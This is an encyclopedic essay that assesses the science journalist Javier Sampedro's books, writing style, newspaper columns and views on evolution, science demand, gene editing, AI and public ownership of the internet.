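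Sampedro's description of Darwinism was out of date, but it had a basis. Fontdevila himself summarises the consensus of 1947 as gradual change in populations, through natural selection acting on small mutations and new combinations of genes. By 2002 most biologists accepted a much wider range of mutations, and many of them still called their view Darwinism. If the term is defined that broadly, Sampedro disagrees with them mostly about what to call Darwinism.

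The notice in Ciencias only praises the book. It consists largely of Sampedro's own opinions and a long quotation from Morata, neither of which is an independent judgement of the argument. Morata calls the book a synthesis of the classical theories of evolution in the light of two decades of new biology.

Fontdevila's lecture "Reconstruyendo a Darwin" never mentions Sampedro or cites his book, although its title reads like a direct reply. In his introduction, Fontdevila complains that some people, following postmodern fashion, talk of "deconstructing" Darwin, and he may well have had the book in mind. But the opponents he identifies are certain geneticists who study the evolution of development, and he answers their claims about body form. He mentions the merger of cells only as a comparison, when describing how genomes put mobile pieces of DNA to use, so his defence of gradualism does not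 address Sampedro's best case.

### El siglo de la ciencia

Sampedro published a collection of his newspaper columns in 2004 and then wrote a history of twentieth-century science, *El siglo de la ciencia* (Ediciones Península, 2009). The book covers the century's physics and biology alongside its wars and art. The physics begins with Max Planck's work on quantum theory in 1900 and Albert Einstein's on relativity in 1905. The biology runs from the rediscovery of Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, also in 1900, to the double helix and the genome projects.

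The publisher's synopsis includes a story about the physicist Lord Kelvin, who supposedly believed at the end of the nineteenth century that only details remained to be cleared up. Historians have found no good source for that remark, and in a 1900 lecture Kelvin described two "clouds" over the physics of his day, which were close to the problems that led to relativity and quantum mechanics.

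## His journalism and his column at El País

The most detailed study of Sampedro's journalism is Sergi Cortiñas Rovira's doctoral thesis, defended in 2006. Cortiñas Rovira analysed the 532 science pieces in his catalogue, then picked 25 and interviewed Sampedro about them in depth. He favoured the most innovative pieces but kept a range of subjects and formats.

Sampedro's medical pieces, mostly on cancer, AIDS and heart disease, followed the news. He often wrote about evolution when it was not in the news, and told Cortiñas Rovira that he covered the subject more for personal reasons.

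Cortiñas Rovira found that Sampedro used simple words, defined every technical term and assumed no prior knowledge. He also thought Sampedro did his best work outside the inverted pyramid, the standard news format, which runs from the most important fact to the least. In longer interpretive pieces, Sampedro could use dialogue, jokes, anecdotes and comparisons with music or films. In May 2002, for instance, he published an article headlined "Las hormigas argentinas firman la paz en Europa" (Argentine ants sign a peace in Europe). Biologists had just reported that Argentine ants from nests along some 6,000 kilometres of coast, from Italy to the Atlantic side of Spain, do not fight when they meet.

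### Where the style came from

Cortiñas Rovira traces the style to Peter Lawrence's laboratory in Cambridge, where Lawrence taught Sampedro to write scientific papers that anyone without specialist knowledge could understand. No paper on segment polarity genes could literally meet that standard, but it is a good rule for a newspaper. Lawrence had worked with Francis Crick, and the two published an article on the fly's compartments in 1975. Sampedro called Crick's papers a marvel. He summed up Crick's approach by comparing a scientist to an insect near a light bulb, which should fly straight into the bulb and burn rather than keep circling it.

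Stephen Jay Gould was the popular science writer who influenced Sampedro most. Sampedro said Gould had "reinvented" scientific writing by bringing in the first person and the tone of an essay, when scientists usually wrote coldly and impersonally. He also admired Richard Dawkins for his metaphors, Steven Pinker for his humour, and Carl Sagan, whose *Cosmos* and *The Dragons of Eden* he had read. The working journalist he most admired was Natalie Angier of The New York Times.

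The evidence for Lawrence's influence is the strongest, because he supervised Sampedro and gave him specific instructions. For the popular writers, Cortiñas Rovira looked for similarities in the texts and then asked Sampedro about them, but a writer who admires Gould is likely to agree that he resembles him. A Catalan summary of the thesis, *Divulgar la ciència a audiències àmplies a través de la premsa generalista* (Cortiñas i Rovira, 2007), says the interviews were meant to confirm or reject the inferred influences, but it mentions none that Sampedro rejected.

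Cortiñas Rovira also set out to find English and American influences and compared Sampedro mainly with English-language authors, so he was less likely to notice others. Yet the closest imitation he describes is of the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges. In August 2003 Sampedro wrote a column about a Japanese project to catalogue human ideas and modelled it, sometimes word for word, on Borges's story "Tlön, Uqbar, Orbis Tertius". Cortiñas Rovira prints the two openings together but leaves Borges out of his final list of ten influences.

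The thesis covers only Sampedro, so it cannot show how unusual he was among Spanish science writers. Its tone is admiring, and Cortiñas Rovira bases his claim that this way of writing works better on his own reading. He did not test how much readers understood or remembered. Francescutti (2022) is more detached. *Cómo opina la prensa sobre ciencia y tecnología* counts all the opinion pieces on science and technology that El País and the Barcelona daily La Vanguardia printed in 2016. Francescutti remarks that Cortiñas Rovira "celebrates" Sampedro, but he also counts Sampedro's column in El País's favour. La Vanguardia had a wider range of columnists, he notes, but El País had a staff writer with scientific training covering science news.

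### A short story and a ladder

Sampedro's boldest experiment was a short story, "El genoma de un hombre perfecto" (The genome of a perfect man), which El País published on 18 February 2001, two days after the American company Celera published its draft of the human genome. The newspaper's deputy editors had asked him for an article on the prospects for genetic selection.

The piece is set in April 2047. Modesto Plata, one of the first people in Spain born through genome selection, visits a geneticist and asks him to correct his genes. His parents, well-off computer specialists from Toledo, had answered a Celera advertisement in 2006 and chosen his genome before he was conceived. The geneticist assumes that they chose badly. Plata replies that they were well informed and followed very sensible principles, but that he doesn't want the body they picked.

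Many objections to genetic selection depend on something going wrong, such as a technical error or foolish parents. Sampedro's story includes neither, so its ethical point is that one person has made permanent choices about another's body, even if with good intentions. A subheading told readers that the piece was fiction, so Cortiñas Rovira's claim that it broke journalism's rule of truthfulness is an exaggeration.

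The forecast was too early. The first known child whose parents had screened embryos for their genetic risk of common diseases was born in the United States in 2020, thirteen years after Plata. These parents can only choose among the few embryos they have, which gives them much less control than choosing a genome would. In 2019 geneticists estimated that picking the embryo with the tallest predicted height out of ten would add about 2.5 centimetres to a child's expected height.

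Two years later, in "La vida es un texto" (Life is a text), Sampedro explained DNA with a more conventional device, asking readers to imagine an ordinary ladder in which each rung is a pair of chemical units called bases. Most accounts begin instead with two intertwined spirals, which are hard to picture.

The ladder contains four kinds of bases, A, T, G and C. A pairs only with T, and G only with C, so if one side has the sequence ATGC, the other must have TACG. To copy the ladder, a cell splits it down the middle of its rungs. Each half contains the information needed to rebuild the other, so the result is two identical ladders.

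Sampedro compared DNA to a ladder, leaving out the twist that textbooks had long included. This is a reasonable simplification for explaining heredity, because the information is in the order of the rungs, but it hides a mechanical problem. DNA makes a full turn about every ten rungs, so a cell copying a chromosome of 100 million rungs has to undo about ten million turns, which requires special enzymes that cut and rejoin the strands.

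### "Ciencia recreativa"

The Borges imitation appeared in "Ciencia recreativa" (Recreational science), Sampedro's daily August column, which El País ran in its summer supplement alongside celebrity news, puzzles and travel. Readers of the society pages and the weekly supplements expected science there, but in August he had to interest people who had opened the paper for something else.

The pace was also new. The 62 columns, 31 in each of the two Augusts, make up 12% of the pieces that Cortiñas Rovira counted. The other 470 average about seven a month. Cortiñas Rovira knew of few precedents for a daily opinion column on science. The column's name did have a precedent in Spain, where the physics teacher Josep Estalella published *Ciencia recreativa*, a book of experiments and puzzles, in 1918.

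In September 2004, Aguilar published all 62 columns as *¿Con qué sueñan las moscas?*, subtitled "science without traumas in 62 pills". The columns cover recent discoveries and require no background knowledge. The column had returned for a third summer that August.

### Too little demand

By 2008 Sampedro had concluded that the main problem of science communication in Spain was a lack of demand. In his article that year, he argued that the supply of science writing and information was good. Large publishers translated successful English-language science books within a year or two, and two specialised series had published the best titles for decades. Newspapers had given science more space since the 1980s. The internet offered everything from the human genome to physicists' current arguments, much of it free.

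He was broadly right about supply, though he overstated some details. He said both book series had run for more than 30 years, but one of them, Metatemas, began in 1983. He also described a comparison of Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by the journal *Nature* as a technical draw. The reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, but with smaller errors included, Wikipedia had about four per article and Britannica about three.

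His evidence about public demand for science is weaker. Sampedro did not believe surveys reporting that the public wanted more science, because television channels showed science programmes in the small hours. He did not think the schedulers were "a band of sadists", so he took the late slots as proof that few people wanted to watch. But any programme shown at one in the morning will have a small audience, so the slot may be a cause of the low ratings as well as a result.

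He had good reason to distrust the surveys, because people tend to exaggerate their interest in subjects that sound respectable. In Spain's 2008 national survey on science, only about one in ten people mentioned science or technology when asked to name, unprompted, topics that interested them. By 2014 the figure was about 15%, which is still low but suggests that demand can grow.

Sampedro also cited the 3,000 regular buyers of each book in a science series. He thought 100,000 educated readers would be an ambitious but possible target. But the 3,000 are loyal customers of a specialised series, and are a poor guide to how many people would buy an attractive book marketed by a large publisher. Press reviews, at least, were lagging behind demand. Francescutti later described popular science as enjoying a publishing boom in Spain, but he found only 23 reviews of science books and exhibitions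 in the two newspapers in all of 2016, which seemed few to him.

Sampedro's own history of newspaper science also weakens the contrast, because in his account the supply of science coverage helped to create demand for it. He recalled that Spanish papers copied the weekly science supplement of The New York Times, and that even after some of these supplements closed, readers and editors were still used to a reasonable amount of science.

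His practical advice is more convincing than his diagnosis. "People don't eat bricks", he wrote, using the Spanish slang for a dull, heavy text, and telling them how nutritious bricks are will not change that. He thought a science communicator's first duty was to be read, and he advised colleagues to borrow the techniques of novelists and film-makers, to stop selling cures for cancer and to tell the story of discovery as an intellectual adventure.

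In October 2020 El País published an illustrated article by Javier Salas and Mariano Zafra explaining how the coronavirus spreads through the air in a living room, a bar and a classroom. It became the most-read article ever on the paper's website. The presentation was as inventive as Sampedro could have wished, but people read it because they were afraid of falling ill, so practical need can attract readers at least as well as adventure.

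### The opinion columns

His later columns argue more openly. *¿Y si la Ciencia no es lo que tú crees?* (What if science is not what you think?), which El Escéptico reprinted in part in 2013, begins with a ruler who believes that his race, "or his village, for that matter", is superior. Sampedro writes that the ruler will not get his way without independent, high-quality science to support him, and that a magnate cannot persuade people that his toothpaste or his media are the best without evidence. The lively opening ends by asking whether we have the reliable science this requires. His claims are much too hopeful as history, since governments have imposed racial doctrines without good science, and cigarette companies sold their product for decades despite the evidence against it.

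In a later column on farming, a subject closer to his own training, Sampedro praises about a dozen gene-editing projects for African crops and blames European countries for repressing the technology for more than 20 years under pressure from environmental groups. That timeline only works if he includes older genetically modified crops, which often carry genes from other species. CRISPR, the tool that made precise editing cheap, dates from 2012, and the EU's highest court ruled only in 2018 that edited plants fell under the strict rules of 2001. Critics also worry that companies will patent edited seeds and make small farmers dependent on them, which could happen even if the plants are safe. The EU has moved toward Sampedro's position on regulation, with negotiators agreeing in December 2025 to exempt many edited plants from the strict rules.

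Elsewhere he maintains that major scientific advances always precede technological innovation. His own field provides a good example. Five years after he published his experiments on *patched*, geneticists found that damage to the human version of the gene causes a common skin cancer, and in 2012 the United States approved a drug that blocks the same signalling pathway. Nobody studying fly larvae in 1991 was looking for a cancer drug. But "always" is too strong, because engineers built steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics.

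### Artificial intelligence and the internet

Artificial intelligence was already a regular subject in El País before Sampedro's recent columns. Francescutti counted 26 opinion pieces on robotics and AI there in 2016. Half were ambivalent, and the rest split almost evenly among favourable, critical and neutral.

In 2023 Sampedro presented AI as a powerful tool for science and medicine. The next year half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over half a century. Medicine has moved more slowly, because drugs designed with the help of AI still need years of trials in patients.

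Another column traces AI to secret weapons research during the Second World War. This is partly true, since today's AI descends from both wartime computers and ideas with more peaceful origins. The American army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate the paths of artillery shells, and British codebreakers built another in secret. But Alan Turing had already described a general-purpose computing machine in 1936, in a paper on the foundations of mathematics, and a psychiatrist and a young logician produced the first mathematical model of a network of nerve cells in 1943.

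Sampedro has also written about a war between living and silicon brains, which he says began around the time of Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him at chess in 1997, and has intensified in the last few years. The last serious chess match between a world champion and a computer was in 2006. The computer won, and professionals now train with programs that none of them could beat. People have since begun comparing humans and machines in writing, programming and mathematical research, where AI has advanced very quickly. "War" is a misleading word for much of this, since people mostly use the machines to do their own work, though it may feel more accurate to someone whose job is at risk.

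In a column about purpose, Sampedro wrote that attributing a goal in life to living beings and to other people is a useful way to navigate the world, but not necessarily correct. Daniel Dennett, whose work he admired, called this habit the intentional stance. One of Dennett's main examples was a chess computer, whose moves are easiest to predict by assuming that it wants to win. Dennett saw a closer link between usefulness and truth than Sampedro did. He argued that if describing something as having goals reliably predicts what it does, the description matches a real pattern, and there may be no further fact about whether the goals are genuine.

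In "The internet is not theirs", Sampedro argues that people's access to knowledge should not depend, at least "not exclusively", on the whims of a few Silicon Valley billionaires, and that the internet should move towards being a public service. In 2008 he had recommended Google as a good way to find scientific information and worried mainly about whether readers would check who had published a page.

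The historical record supports Sampedro's account of where the internet came from. In Review of Democracy's *Why Waste Our Data in Online Malls?* (2022), the writer Ben Tarnoff recalls that a US federal agency, the National Science Foundation, still controlled the internet in the early 1990s, when mainly academic researchers used it. In 1995 the agency decided to hand it over to private companies without setting conditions, receiving compensation or keeping any part of it public. The public therefore paid for much of the early network, though private companies paid for most of what people now use on it.

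That history does not settle who should run it now. Eurozine's *Can the internet be governed by its users* includes the view that commercial social media harm the public interest, but that calls for an "information commons" go too far, and that owners should keep their platforms and obey democratically set rules. The EU has taken this route, and in December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million for breaking its transparency rules. Under public ownership, a government could make decisions about information as arbitrarily as any billionaire, a serious danger that regulation avoids.

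But a fine does not give users an alternative, and Sampedro's "not exclusively" makes his position easier to defend because he can accept private platforms and still want a public one beside them. The state would not have to run the public platform. Wikipedia, which he recommended in 2008, belongs to a non-profit foundation, and volunteers write it.

Other Spanish-language writers have applied a similar argument to AI. Diéguez (2026) argues in *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles* that the real danger is the elite that controls AI, and that this elite spreads fear of an apocalypse so that governments will let it act without regulation. López Blanco (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial*, likewise places the risk in the judgement of the people who design and manage the systems, and wants the law to regulate those people rather than algorithms. However, some of the researchers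 who warn of catastrophe work at universities and are calling for stricter regulation. They also point out that an AI system can behave in ways its developers did not intend, and that changing the owner of such a system would not be enough to make it safe.
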